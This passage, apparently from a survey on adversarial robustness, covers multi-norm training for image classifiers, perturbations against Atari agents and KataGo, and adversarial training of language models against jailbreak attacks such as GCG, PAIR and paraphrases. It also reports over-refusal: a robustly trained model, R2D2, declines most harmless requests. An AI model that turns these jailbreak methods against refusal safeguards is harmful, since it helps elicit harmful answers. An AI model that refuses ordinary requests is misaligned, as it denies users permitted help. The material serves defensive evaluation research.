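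Training on several norms also improved robustness to families not used in training. Croce and Hein tested a WideResNet-28-10 on eight such families, including snow, elastic warps and patches. Average accuracy was 30.5% with ℓ∞ training and 40.4% with E-AT, their multi-norm method, while union accuracy rose from 2.0% to 15.9%. Fog was again an exception, with accuracy of 47.3% for the ordinary network, 36.0% for the ℓ∞-trained one and 34.8% for the E-AT one.

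### Adding families as they appear

A developer may learn of a new attack only after releasing a model. Fine-tuning the model on that attack alone can make it less robust to earlier ones. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) took a CIFAR-10 network trained on ℓ2 noise and fine-tuned it on small warps. Its accuracy under ℓ2 noise fell from 69.7% to 45.5%.

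Their remedy is to penalize the largest distance that an attack can move the class scores from their values on the clean picture. This rests on a bound similar to the one from 2022, in which the gap in loss between two attacks is at most a constant times the sum of these distances for the two attacks, averaged over a sample of pictures, plus a term for sampling error. The bound doesn't require either perturbation set to contain the other. With the penalty in both stages of training, accuracy under ℓ2 noise fell only from 69.8% to 62.2%. The penalty also raised the initial network's accuracy under warps from 2.1% to 48.2%, before the network had trained on any warps.

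The full experiment introduced ℓ2 noise, warps, ℓ∞ noise and colour shifts one after another, with ten epochs of fine-tuning for each new family. The table compares the final networks with ones trained on all four families from the start:

| Training | Average accuracy | Union accuracy | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, worst of the set | 54.2% | 37.4% | 61.1 |
| From scratch, random choice | 54.3% | 30.8% | 13.2 |
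| Fine-tuned on the worst known family | 57.7% | 36.0% | 26.8 |
| Fine-tuned on one family per batch | 54.4% | 29.4% | 15.7 |
| The same, with the penalty | 58.9% | 34.9% | 26.9 |

Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues emphasise that the penalised network beats training from scratch on average accuracy. But its union accuracy is lower than that of both versions that train on the worst family, and fine-tuning on the worst known family took the same total time as the penalised version. The penalty's practical advantage is that most of the training time comes before release, so adapting to the fourth family took 3.4 hours, compared with 8.5 for fine-tuning on the worst family. On CIFAR-100 and on ImageNette, a ten-class part of ImageNet, training from scratch did better.

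Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, trained on 21 attacks. In a preliminary test, they fine-tuned an ℓ∞-trained network on one family after another and recorded how each step changed accuracy under the others. Training on noise improved robustness to most other families, such as snow and JPEG-space noise, but training on those families usually reduced robustness to noise. Across all pairs of families, the losses outweighed the gains.

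Their method, calibrated adversarial sampling (CAS), treats the choice of attack as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a player repeatedly picks among slot machines with unknown payouts. It uses one attack per training step and chooses it as follows:

1. Estimate how quickly the loss under each attack has fallen over its most recent uses.
2. Estimate the side effects. When the loss under some other attack has changed between its last two uses, credit or blame the attacks used in between, in proportion to how often each one came up.
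3. Add the two estimates, and give a bonus to attacks that have rarely come up.
4. Draw the next attack at random, with higher-scoring attacks more likely.

The table gives average accuracy over the 21 attacks, with extra weight on noise for CIFAR-10 and on snow, blur and fog for SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 51.4% | 55.9% | 40 minutes |
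| All attacks, averaged | 51.5% | 56.3% | 13.1 hours |
| All attacks, conflicting gradients adjusted (PCGrad) | 52.1% | 57.6% | 13.3 hours |
| CAS | 51.8% | 57.8% | 40 minutes |

CAS comes close to PCGrad or slightly beats it in about a twentieth of the time. But random choice is just as fast, and on CIFAR-10 it trails CAS by only 0.4 points, which is about the variation between runs. CAS has a clearer lead over random choice on SVHN, at almost two points. A network can also score well on a weighted average while failing almost completely on one family.

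### Whether the trade-off is fundamental

The theorem on mutually exclusive families depends on altered inputs from one class looking exactly like altered inputs from the other. Real images at the usual perturbation budgets don't seem to meet this condition. In Kaufmann and colleagues' tests, people still recognised most of the altered images, so the images kept enough information to identify the class. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the attacks targeted networks and not people.

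Limited training data may explain part of the trade-off. Tramèr and Boneh trained CIFAR-10 networks on two families of perturbations. The networks had enough capacity to reach 100% accuracy on the training images, but their robustness carried over poorly to new images. In Croce and Hein's fine-tuning experiments, a WideResNet-28-10 with 500,000 extra training images reached 50.1% union accuracy, while a larger WideResNet-34-20 without them reached 46.2%.

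Current training methods therefore look like the main obstacle at these budgets, but nobody has proved that a network can avoid the trade-off on real images. The largest network that Croce and Hein fine-tuned lost 11.3 points under ℓ∞ noise, even with the extra images. The short fine-tuning may explain some of that loss, since union accuracy improved steadily with more epochs in their other tests.

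## The same test on game-playing agents and language models

An image classifier gives one answer per picture, while a game-playing agent chooses thousands of actions in a row and a language model writes text of any length. Developers have applied adversarial training to both agents and language models, and researchers have tested the trained systems against perturbations that differ from those used in training.

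### Changes that ignore the agent's policy

Atari video games provide the most direct test of adversarial training against perturbations that an attacker can compute without the model. A neural network estimates the future score Q(s, a) for each possible action a from the screen s. The agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, is to take the action with the highest estimate. In *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, Korkmaz (2023) altered the screens during play and measured how much of its score the agent lost.

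She compares two kinds of change. A policy-dependent change may use anything about the policy, including its gradient. Her example is the Carlini-Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change, in an ℓp norm, that makes the network choose a different action. A policy-independent change follows a fixed rule that uses only the screen, so anyone who knows the rule can predict the perturbation. Her definition requires such a rule to harm every policy in a given set.

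A change of either kind counts as a high-sensitivity direction if it cuts the expected total score below a chosen fraction and the altered screen still looks similar to the original. Korkmaz measures similarity with LPIPS, the estimate of human perception that perceptual adversarial training also uses. An LPIPS distance of 0 means that the screens are identical to the measuring network. She tried six policy-independent changes:

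- **Brightness and contrast:** multiply every pixel by α and add β.
- **Blur:** replace every pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, 3 by 3 or 5 by 5 pixels.
- **Rotation:** turn the screen by 1.4 to 5 degrees.
- **Shift:** move the screen by one or two pixels.
- **Compression:** discard fine detail, which leaves the blocky artifacts familiar from JPEG files.
- **Perspective:** tilt the screen so that no corner moves by more than 1 to 3 pixels.

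To compare games with different scoring, she reports the impact of a change:

impact = (normal score − score under the change) / (normal score − lowest possible score)

An impact of 0 means no loss, and an impact of 1 means that the agent does as badly as the game allows. The table gives the impact in each game, with the LPIPS distance in brackets:

| Game | Carlini-Wagner | Brightness and contrast | Perspective |
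|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.982 (0.066) | 0.966 (0.031) | 0.998 (0.040) |
| JamesBond | 0.451 (0.262) | 0.913 (0.011) | 0.865 (0.012) |
| Pong | 0.995 (0.613) | 1.000 (0.219) | 0.996 (0.014) |
| Riverraid | 0.928 (0.271) | 0.951 (0.215) | 0.968 (0.042) |
| TimePilot | 0.567 (0.134) | 0.663 (0.105) | 0.624 (0.044) |

The difference in impact is largest in JamesBond, where the agent averaged 285 points under the Carlini-Wagner attack and 45 under the change in brightness and contrast, although the second change was much smaller in LPIPS. That change used α = 0.9 and β = 20, which, on a scale from 0 to 255, turns a black pixel very dark grey and leaves a pixel at 200 unchanged. In most of the other games, the differences in impact are small or within the margin of error, so the simple changes do about as much damage at a smaller LPIPS distance.

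The figures in the table show only how fragile policies are without adversarial training. Korkmaz later repeats the test in BankHeist and Pong with both ordinary and adversarially trained policies, and the results for the ordinary ones match the table almost exactly.

It also doesn't show that policy-independent changes beat the best policy-dependent attack. The Carlini-Wagner attack minimises an ℓp norm instead of LPIPS, and it tries to change the agent's next action regardless of how much that lowers the score. An attack that minimised the final score within an LPIPS budget might do better. Some of the simple changes are also easy to see. In Riverraid, the settings were α = 2.4 and β = −275, which on the same scale turn every pixel below about 115 black.

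### Adversarially trained policies under the same changes

Korkmaz tested two methods for making policies robust to ℓ∞ noise. The first, SA-DDQN, adds a penalty to the training loss:

max( max over s′ in B(s) and a ≠ a* of [ Q(s′, a) − Q(s′, a*) ], −c )

B(s) contains every noisy version of the screen allowed by the budget, and a* is the action the agent prefers on the unaltered screen. The penalty is high if some allowed noise makes another action look better than a*, and it stops falling once a* leads by at least c everywhere in B(s). The second method, RADIAL, calculates upper and lower bounds on Q for all allowed noise and penalises overlaps between the bounds of different actions. RADIAL doesn't search for perturbations, so it is adversarial training only in a loose sense.

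With the same settings as before, nearly every change ruined every policy. Testing two robust methods on two games with six changes gave 24 results, and the impact was at least 0.95 in 20 of them. In the other four, the robust policy did better than the ordinary one. Three of these involved blur, including the only large difference in BankHeist, where blur had an impact of 0.983 on the ordinary policy and 0.003 on SA-DDQN. On this test alone, adversarial training seems to help a little or make no difference.

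The case against adversarial training comes from a second test, in which Korkmaz varied the size of the changes. Raising the brightness by a β between 3.1 and 20 made the adversarially trained policies collapse, with an impact close to 1, but hardly affected the ordinary policy. She reports that adversarially trained policies were also less robust across a wide range of settings for contrast, rotation and compression.

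Adding β to every pixel is a form of ℓ∞ noise, with size β/255 if pixels run from 0 to 255. SA-DDQN is certified only up to 1/255, and even the smallest of these brightness changes is about three times that size. The collapse is therefore as much a failure against larger perturbations from the training family as a failure against a new family. It is surprising because a policy that was not trained against ℓ∞ noise withstands the same change.

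The evidence covers only a few Atari games, and the comparison at fixed settings covers two. Korkmaz also used different settings for each game, such as rotations of 1.4 degrees in BankHeist and 5 degrees in TimePilot. The results show how much damage a suitably chosen change can do, but they don't measure the damage from a typical one. She also did not compare the changes by their cosine with the input gradient, so some may be gradient-aligned even though she computed them without the policy.

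Her explanation is that adversarial training protects against high-frequency changes and leaves policies more sensitive in other parts of the spectrum. An earlier study, Korkmaz's *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* (2021), supports this. She used the Carlini-Wagner attack to find the smallest perturbation that changes the agent's action in RoadRunner, BankHeist and Freeway. She found such perturbations for SA-DDQN even below its certified limit of 1/255. They contained more low-frequency content than those for ordinary policies, much as Yin and colleagues had found for image classifiers.

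The 2021 study also maps which pixels matter. It sets one pixel at a time to zero and records how much estimated value the agent loses if this changes its action. To measure how widely the losses spread, Korkmaz divides the ℓ1 norm of the map by its ℓ2 norm. If k pixels mattered equally and the others not at all, this ratio would be √k, so its square gives a rough count of sensitive pixels. The screens have 84 by 84 pixels, or 7,056:

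| Game | Ratio, ordinary | Ratio, SA-DDQN | Sensitive pixels, ordinary | Sensitive pixels, SA-DDQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 53.7 | 20.5 | about 2,900 | about 420 |
| BankHeist | 38.4 | 4.9 | about 1,500 | about 24 |
| RoadRunner | 33.1 | 11.3 | about 1,100 | about 130 |
| Pong | 49.8 | 1.95 | about 2,500 | about 4 |

Adversarial training concentrated the sensitivity in far fewer pixels and sometimes moved it to a different part of the screen. In RoadRunner, the ordinary policy was most sensitive to several rows in an area the agent can't enter, while the adversarially trained policy was most sensitive to a column elsewhere. In BankHeist, the two patterns looked alike. Korkmaz concludes that the training removes some sensitivities and creates others. The ratio measures only how the losses are spread, not how large they are, so a lower ratio doesn't by itself mean that a policy is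 more or less robust.

### Go programs and newly trained opponents

In the board game Go, an attacker can use legal moves alone, without altering the input. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an opponent trained solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The opponent won more than 97% of its games, even when KataGo searched deeply enough to play at a superhuman level. Amateurs can beat it easily. Its main method is the cyclic attack, in which KataGo's stones form a ring and KataGo doesn't detect that the opponent is about to capture them.

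Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether training could remove this weakness in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* Their attackers could query KataGo's network any number of times but could not see its weights or compute gradients through it. Each attacker learned by playing against a frozen copy of the program. The perturbation family is all legal play, with no limit on size, and the search method is training a new opponent.

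Tseng and colleagues studied two forms of adversarial training. KataGo's developer had already introduced the first, which started a small share of KataGo's practice games, at first 0.08%, from hand-written positions with rings. For the second, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of training KataGo against the latest attacker and then the attacker against the improved KataGo. Both methods worked against known attacks. The version trained on hand-written positions never lost to the original attacker, and after the nine rounds KataGo lost only a few percent of its games against the attackers from earlier rounds.

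New attackers did much better. The third column gives the number of search steps (visits) KataGo used per move. KataGo plays at a superhuman level with about 64 or more visits.

| KataGo's training | New attacker | Visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written positions, to December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-written positions, to December 2023 | Cyclic attack, retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
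| Hand-written positions, to May 2024 | Cyclic attack with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Cyclic attack, trained separately | 512 | 81% |

These attackers also took fairly little computing power to train. The gift attacker took 6% of the computing power used to train its victim, the last attacker of the nine rounds 26%, and the separately trained one less than 5%.

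Most of the attacks still used rings, with a different size, position or arrangement of stones inside. People barely notice these differences and defend against all the versions equally well, but KataGo's defence didn't carry over from one to the next. So a stronger search mostly found new members of a family KataGo had already trained on. The gift attack is different in kind, because it leads KataGo to give up two stones and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from taking its compensation.

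The training did make attacks harder. The separately trained attacker won 81% of its games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack took relatively little computing power. In the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training against them. They suggest that training against enough attacks might eventually protect a Go program completely, but that researchers would first need faster ways to find them.

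Tseng and colleagues also ruled out the explanation that the weakness comes from convolutional networks, which KataGo and similar programs use. These networks process the board in small neighbourhoods, so they might fail to recognise a large ring. The researchers trained a strong program with a transformer instead, and a retrained cyclic attacker still won 78% of its games against it at 65,536 visits.

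### What an attacker can change in a language model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and transforms these lists through many layers to predict the next token. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests. A robustness evaluation alters such requests and reports the share that still lead to a harmful answer. This share is called the attack success rate, and a lower rate is better for the defender.

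Four perturbation families take the place of pixel noise:

| Family | What changes | What limits the change |
|---|---|---|
| Appended tokens | A string added to the request | The number of tokens |
| Rewritten requests | The wording of the whole request | It must still ask for the same thing |
| Embedding noise | The numbers that represent each token | A norm, as with pixel noise |
| Activation noise | The numbers inside the network | A norm |

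Tokens can't change by a small amount, so an attacker can't simply follow the gradient from one text to another. Embedding noise and activation noise are continuous, so PGD works on them much as it does on images. But most altered embeddings don't correspond to any text, so someone who can only type a request can't produce them. In training, they mainly serve as a substitute for altered text that takes less compute to find.

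Training also has to deal with many possible outputs. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, use a loss of the form

−log P(safe answer | x + δ) + log P(harmful answer | x + δ)

where δ is the perturbation that makes one chosen harmful answer most likely. The loss rewards the model for moving toward a refusal and away from that answer. A further term keeps the model useful on ordinary requests. The search for δ is therefore targeted, although an evaluation usually counts any harmful answer as a success.

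*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) moves the perturbation δ deeper into the network. If f is the part of the network up to some layer and g is the rest, training uses the output g(f(x) + δ) instead of g(f(x)).

### Training on appended tokens

*HarmBench* (2024), a standard test of 18 attack methods, included a model called R2D2 that had trained on appended tokens. Finding one such perturbation from scratch took about 20 minutes, so the training program kept a pool of 180 and updated a few of them at every step. The natural comparison is Zephyr 7B, which started from the same base model but had no adversarial training:

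| Attack | Family | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Appended tokens, as in training | 69.5% | 5.5% |
| AutoDAN | Generated prompts | 75.0% | 17.0% |
| Human-written prompts | Prompts collected from people | 66.0% | 13.6% |
| PAP | Paraphrases | 32.9% | 24.3% |
| PAIR | Automated rewriting | 58.8% | 48.0% |
| TAP | Automated rewriting | 66.5% | 60.8% |

Every attack succeeded less often against R2D2 than against Zephyr. The success rate fell by 92% for GCG, the attack used in training, but by only 18% for PAIR and 9% for TAP. The overall averages include requests for copyrighted text, on which few attacks succeed against either model. On the plain harmful requests, GCG never succeeded against R2D2, while TAP succeeded 76.5% of the time. *HarmBench* attributes the smaller gains to how much those attacks differ from GCG, and suggests training on several different attacks.

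### Training on embedding noise

Xhonneux and colleagues asked whether robustness to embedding noise carries over to altered text. Their method, CAT, uses ten gradient steps to find the noise it adds, which is 5% to 10% of the size of a typical embedding. Computing one perturbation takes 20 passes through the network, compared with about 2,570 for R2D2.

Robustness carried over unevenly. On Gemma and Zephyr, the success rates of all three text attacks (GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR) fell. On Phi-3 and Mistral, PAIR still succeeded often. A variant called CAPO, which keeps the model close to its original behaviour instead of training it on ordinary requests, did better. None of the three attacks succeeded on any of 40 requests against Phi-3 trained with CAPO, though this result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%.

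The gain came from the noise, because fine-tuning Gemma the same way without attacks didn't make it more robust. Training with a single gradient step worked about as well as training with ten, so there was no sign of the collapse that one-step training can cause in image classifiers. Xhonneux and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding noise and its loss under GCG. But the reported p-value of 0.0075 corresponds to only four models, all versions of Gemma, so the correlation is weak evidence that embedding noise can stand in for text attacks in general.

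### Comparing the families side by side

*MixAT* (2025) compared models trained on different families under the same seven tests. These were the six attacks in the table above and the unaltered request. The results below are for Zephyr 7B:

| Trained on | GCG | PAP | PAIR | At least one of the seven | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.0% | 87.5% | 97.5% | 100.0% | 98.8% |
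| Appended tokens (R2D2) | 0.0% | 65.0% | 7.5% | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| Embedding noise (CAT) | 5.0% | 40.0% | 42.5% | 70.0% | 50.8% |
| Activation noise | 20.0% | 30.0% | 27.5% | 52.5% | 38.4% |
| Paraphrases | 55.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| Paraphrases with embedding noise (MixAT) | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 15.0% | 74.0% |
| The same, plus appended tokens | 2.5% | 0.0% | 5.0% | 7.5% | 56.4% |

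Training on appended tokens stopped GCG completely but left the model vulnerable to paraphrases, and training on paraphrases did the reverse. Each model gave a harmful answer to 77.5% of the requests under at least one test. An evaluator who ran only GCG would have ranked R2D2 first, and one who ran only PAP would have ranked it last among the adversarially trained models.

MixAT first paraphrases a request and then adds embedding noise to the paraphrase. A simpler version trains on paraphrases and embedding noise separately. At least one test succeeded on 22.5% of requests against the simpler version, compared with 15.0% against MixAT. On Llama 3 8B, the rates were 37.5% for the simpler version and 25.0% for MixAT. These results fit Tramèr and Boneh's finding that a mixture of two families can contain harmful perturbations that neither family contains alone. MixAT also searches for new perturbations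 during training. When it instead used perturbations computed once on the original model, the success rate on Llama 3 rose from 25.0% to 52.5%.

Some of the robustness comes from refusing too much. The last column gives the share of 250 harmless requests that each model answered. R2D2 answered only a third of them, which makes its low attack success rates less impressive. Xhonneux and colleagues also found that R2D2 refused innocent requests, such as one for a story, when they were phrased like the harmful requests in its training.

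The results for activation noise vary most. The version in the table also lost general ability, scoring 22.9% on a multiple-choice test where guessing gives 25%. Another version scored 55.4% on that test, close to the original model's 56.2%, but lost more than 20 points on each of two other multiple-choice tests. It also gave a harmful answer to 97.5% of the harmful requests under at least one of the seven tests. A published Llama 3 model trained on activation noise did much better, at 40.0%, but retraining with the public code gave 67.5%. The method's success seems to depend heavily on its settings.

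All the percentages come from only 40 harmful requests, so each request counts for 2.5 percentage points and a rate of 15% has a standard error of almost 6 points. The sample is large enough to distinguish MixAT from the models trained on a single family, but not from the version with appended tokens.

Two papers report contradictory results for PAIR. On Zephyr, Xhonneux and colleagues measured success rates of 40% against R2D2 and 10% against CAT. *MixAT* reports 7.5% and 42.5%, the reverse order. PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite requests, so its strength may depend on that model, its settings and chance. With so few requests, a ranking under PAIR alone isn't reliable.

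MixAT also remained robust on larger models. At least one attack succeeded on 15.0% of requests for Qwen2.5 14B trained with MixAT, compared with 92.5% with CAT. For Qwen2.5 32B, the rates were 7.5% and 82.5%. Both models are still small compared with the leading commercial ones.

More recent work tries to explain why robustness carries over to attacks not used in training. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) analyses why training on embedding noise can protect against altered text. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Fu and colleagues that training on appended strings of one length can protect against strings whose length is quadratically larger. That result extends the budget within one family and does not cover paraphrases. Testing with a fixed set of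 attacks can also make a model look safer than it is. Xhonneux and colleagues cite adapted attacks that succeeded almost every time against widely used models.

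## How to choose the attacks for an evaluation

The choice of attacks partly determines the result of an evaluation. The language model R2D2 would rank first among its rivals under one attack and last under another. The choice is therefore a source of error, like a small sample, and it usually makes a model look too robust because the attacks miss some harmful perturbations. An evaluator can limit this error by making the decisions in order: state a threat model, choose families that fit it, set budgets, choose a search for each family, check that each search worked, and keep some families hidden from the developer.

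### The threat model comes first

Carlini and colleagues point out that a claim of robustness without a threat model is either impossible to refute or trivially false, since an attacker without limits can swap the picture for another one. They also list three reasons for testing robustness, each of which calls for different attacks: to defend against an attacker, to rule out rare failures that happen by chance, and to measure how far machines still are from human perception.

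For security, the main question is what the attacker may submit. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, distinguish five cases:

| The attacker may submit | Who chooses the original? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A change that nobody can notice | Chance | They found no convincing one |
| Any change that keeps the content | Chance | A pirated boxing match, cropped to evade a copyright filter |
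| Anything that looks ordinary | The attacker | A disguise that fools a face-recognition camera while guards watch |
| Anything that carries a certain content | The attacker | Spam, or malware that still works |
| Anything at all | The attacker | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises faces |

The choice of attacks also depends on whether the defender can respond to them. An attack that doesn't depend on the model, such as a fixed change in brightness, produces a fixed distribution of inputs, and a defender who sees some of them can train on them. Such an attack is a fair test of a model that the developer can't update quickly, but it may reveal little about one that the developer retrains every week.

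### The dispute over families

Gilmer and colleagues surveyed well over fifty papers on defences. Nearly all of these papers gave the attacker a random picture and allowed only changes within a norm ball. The papers only occasionally mentioned a real-world threat, perhaps most often a self-driving car that misreads a subtly altered stop sign. But an attacker who wants to cause a crash can put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which works every time and takes no knowledge of machine learning. Malware authors likewise have no reason to keep a new program similar to an existing one, as long as the new one works.

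Gilmer and colleagues showed that a defence against perturbations within a norm ball can fail against other simple changes. They tested the MNIST network by Mądry and colleagues, then the best defence against ℓ∞ noise of 0.3. Its accuracy fell to 0% when they changed only background pixels, those more than two steps from the digit, without limiting the size of the change. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also fooled the network, in a median of six tries and without access to its parameters.

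In the *test set attack*, the attacker submits ordinary, unaltered pictures until the model gets one wrong. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on such pictures, so it makes this attack easier.

The best argument for the norm ball is its precision. Two research groups can test the same perturbation set and compare their figures, which they could not do with "any change that keeps the content". Carlini and colleagues accept that the norm ball is a very limited model of real threats, but they argue that a model without robustness to small norm-limited noise will almost certainly lack robustness to realistic attacks as well. This must be true if the realistic attacker may make any change that keeps the content, because faint noise is one such change, but it can be wrong if the attacker has fewer options. For example, Tramèr and Boneh's network trained only on rotations and shifts resisted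 rotations but not ℓ∞ noise, so an attacker who could only rotate pictures would usually fail.

Gilmer and colleagues reply that norm-limited noise was meant as a toy problem whose solution would carry over to other problems, but that the best solutions didn't seem to. Later work found somewhat more transfer. Adversarial training helped against most unforeseen families, but often only a little, and fog was a repeated exception. A norm ball is therefore a good way to compare training methods or searches, but it can't support a claim about security unless the evaluator shows that real attackers face a similar limit.

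Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's five authors, disagreed with the others about the test set attack. He argued that the number of inputs a model gets wrong matters less for security than how easily an attacker can find and reuse them. FGSM leads to a single point, which takes up no volume at all, yet an attacker can exploit it precisely because it is predictable. He would weigh accuracy with and without an attack by how often attackers appear. If a defence gives up c points of accuracy on unaltered inputs and gains g points under attack, it pays off when the share of attacked inputs exceeds

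c / (c + g)

provided that all errors are equally costly. In an example that he cites, one defence is better than none if attackers are present at least 7.1% of the time.

The share of inputs that must be attacked before adversarial training improves overall accuracy also depends on the perturbation family. In Kaufmann and colleagues' tests, the ℓ2-trained ResNet-50 was 20.0 points less accurate than the ordinary one on unaltered pictures. It was 34.1 points more accurate under ℓ∞ noise, but only 12.3 points more accurate under the eight core attacks of ImageNet-UA. Its overall accuracy is therefore higher if attackers alter more than 37% of the inputs with ℓ∞ noise, or more than 62% with the core attacks.

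Accidents require a different set of attacks. Gilmer and colleagues note that wind blows stop signs over and that pedestrians wear shirts with road signs printed on them. To estimate how often a model will fail, an evaluator has to sample such events about as often as they occur. A worst-case search shows only whether a failure exists. Carlini and colleagues argue that if a determined attacker finds no failure, one is unlikely to occur by chance, but this holds only for events inside the perturbation set. When an attack does succeed, a harmful perturbation that took a thousand gradient steps to find may never occur by accident. Rossolini's directional risk, which mixes an attack with random noise, is one way to tell such rare errors from common ones.

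### Budgets, and pictures whose right answer changes

Robust accuracy is based on the assumption that no allowed change alters the right answer, which is false if the perturbation budget is large enough. According to Carlini and colleagues, people can often still read an MNIST digit under ℓ∞ noise of 0.3, but noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable.

In the ℓ2 norm, the median distance from an MNIST digit to the nearest picture of a different digit is less than 9. So for at least half of the digits, the point halfway to that neighbour is within 4.5 of both. A classifier can give that point only one label, so it can't be robust on both digits at a budget of 4.5. Li and colleagues used a budget of 4.0 for their second-order attack, which is not far below this.

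Suppose an attack turns an image of a 3 into one that people read as an 8, but the evaluation keeps 3 as the correct label. A model that answers "8" agrees with people, but the evaluation counts an error, so the model looks less robust than it is. The evaluation also counts "3" as a success, even though the meaning of the picture has changed and the model's answer has not.

Ordinary attacks stop when the model's answer changes, so they aren't designed to find errors in which the model keeps its answer after the correct one has changed. Adversarial training with too large a perturbation budget may encourage these errors by training the model to ignore changes that matter. To find them, an evaluator has to search for changes that people notice and the model doesn't, then score the model against the labels people give the altered pictures.

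People should also label a sample of the pictures on which an attack succeeded. Searching for errors tends to turn up ambiguous pictures, so these may be harder to recognise than altered pictures in general. The difficulty also varies between perturbation families. In Kaufmann and colleagues' checks, people had the most trouble with the "glitch" effect, so some of models' errors under glitch may not be clear errors.

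### Checking that each search worked

Most sanity checks use the fact that a stronger attacker can do everything a weaker one can. If the stronger attack does worse, which Gilmer and colleagues call a *hardness inversion*, the search has failed somewhere. Carlini and colleagues recommend these checks, among others:

| Check | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Raise the budget step by step | Accuracy keeps falling or stays level |
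| Remove the budget | The attack succeeds on every picture |
| Double the number of steps | Accuracy stays about the same |
| Try random perturbations | They find no errors that the main attack missed |
| Run targeted and untargeted attacks | Neither finds many errors that the other misses |
| Attack the same model without its defence | The attack succeeds |
| Fix the random numbers in a randomised defence | The attack succeeds |

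Running an attack at increasing budgets can reveal faults in it, because accuracy should eventually fall to chance. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, with pixel values between 0 and 1, the attack can turn every image the same grey, so no model can do better than guessing. If accuracy levels off well above that, the attack is faulty. For attacks that need a fixed budget, the evaluator can use binary search to find the smallest budget at which the attack succeeds on each image.

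Carlini and colleagues suggest running random search on about a hundred images, with a few hundred thousand perturbations for each. The evaluator begins with large perturbations and, after each error, tries only smaller ones. Random search is so weak in high dimensions that finding no errors is little evidence of robustness. But if it finds an error where a gradient attack found none, the gradient attack needs improvement.

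Targeted and untargeted attacks complement each other because they usually change different class scores. Many untargeted attacks lower the model's confidence in the right class, while targeted attacks raise its confidence in a chosen wrong class.

The number of steps an attack needs varies widely. For noise of 8/255, gradient attacks generally converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, while gradient-free attacks can need more than 100,000 queries. Carlini and colleagues cite one case in which a gradient attack took a million steps.

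They warn against treating the list as a test that a defence can pass. A useless defence might meet every item, while the adversarial training by Mądry and colleagues, one of the strongest defences at the time, does not meet them all.

### Automatic signs of a failed attack

Some of these checks can run without human judgement. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, describe six ways in which a gradient attack fails, with a measurable sign and a remedy for each:

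| Failure | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No usable gradient | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | Replace the faulty component when computing the gradient |
| Noisy gradient | The loss differs by 10% or more, on average, at 100 random points within a distance of 0.001 | Average over many random changes |
| Lost success | The search passed through an error but returned a different picture | Return the best picture found |
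| Stopped too early | The last ten steps brought at least 1% of the total progress | Take more steps or larger ones |
| Wrong model attacked | The picture fools a simplified copy but not the full defence | Include the whole defence in the attack |
| Stuck search | The attack fails even without a budget | Change the loss |

The first remedy suits, for example, a defence that rounds pixel values. The attack rounds the values as usual to get the model's output, but computes the gradient as if rounding left them unchanged.

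Attack programs commonly discarded successful images. Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD implementations in the four most widely used attack libraries returned the last image of the search, even if an earlier one had already fooled the model.

Before running the attack, the evaluator checks a few random pictures for the first two failures, since either would make the full run pointless. The evaluator does the next three checks after the attack. If these don't reveal why the attack still fails, the evaluator removes the perturbation budget on a few pictures to see whether the search is stuck.

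The earlier example of a misleading gradient, L(t) = 3 + 3t³ − 0.2t, shows why the sixth check is necessary. PGD from t = 0 steps back and forth between −0.25 and 0 and never reaches the high losses on the right. The gradient exists, the loss is smooth, and the search has stopped making progress, so only the sixth sign appears. Even without a budget, the same search fails to reach high losses, although the loss grows without limit to the right.

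Pintor and colleagues stress that the absence of all six signs doesn't prove robustness, just as a program that passes its tests may still contain bugs.

### An adaptive attack, from start to finish

An adaptive attack is tailored to the details of one particular defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* describes attacks that got past thirteen published defences, nearly all of which had already been tested against attacks that their designers considered adaptive. One of these defences, k-Winners-Take-All by Xiao and colleagues, keeps the k largest outputs in each layer of the network and sets the others to zero.

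With k = 2, a layer with outputs of 0.90, 0.80, 0.79 and 0.10 keeps the two largest and passes on 0.90, 0.80, 0 and 0. If a tiny change to the picture raises the third output to 0.81, the layer passes on 0.90, 0, 0.81 and 0 instead. With many such jumps, the gradient at a picture is valid only very close to that picture. The designers intended this. With this defence, they reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ noise of 8/255 of 13.1% for an ordinary network and 50.0% for an adversarially trained one.

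The evaluators proceeded as follows:

1. They read the paper and noticed that its tests relied on gradient attacks with only 20 to 40 steps and on transfer attacks, which are often weak. It had no attacks that query the model directly without gradients.
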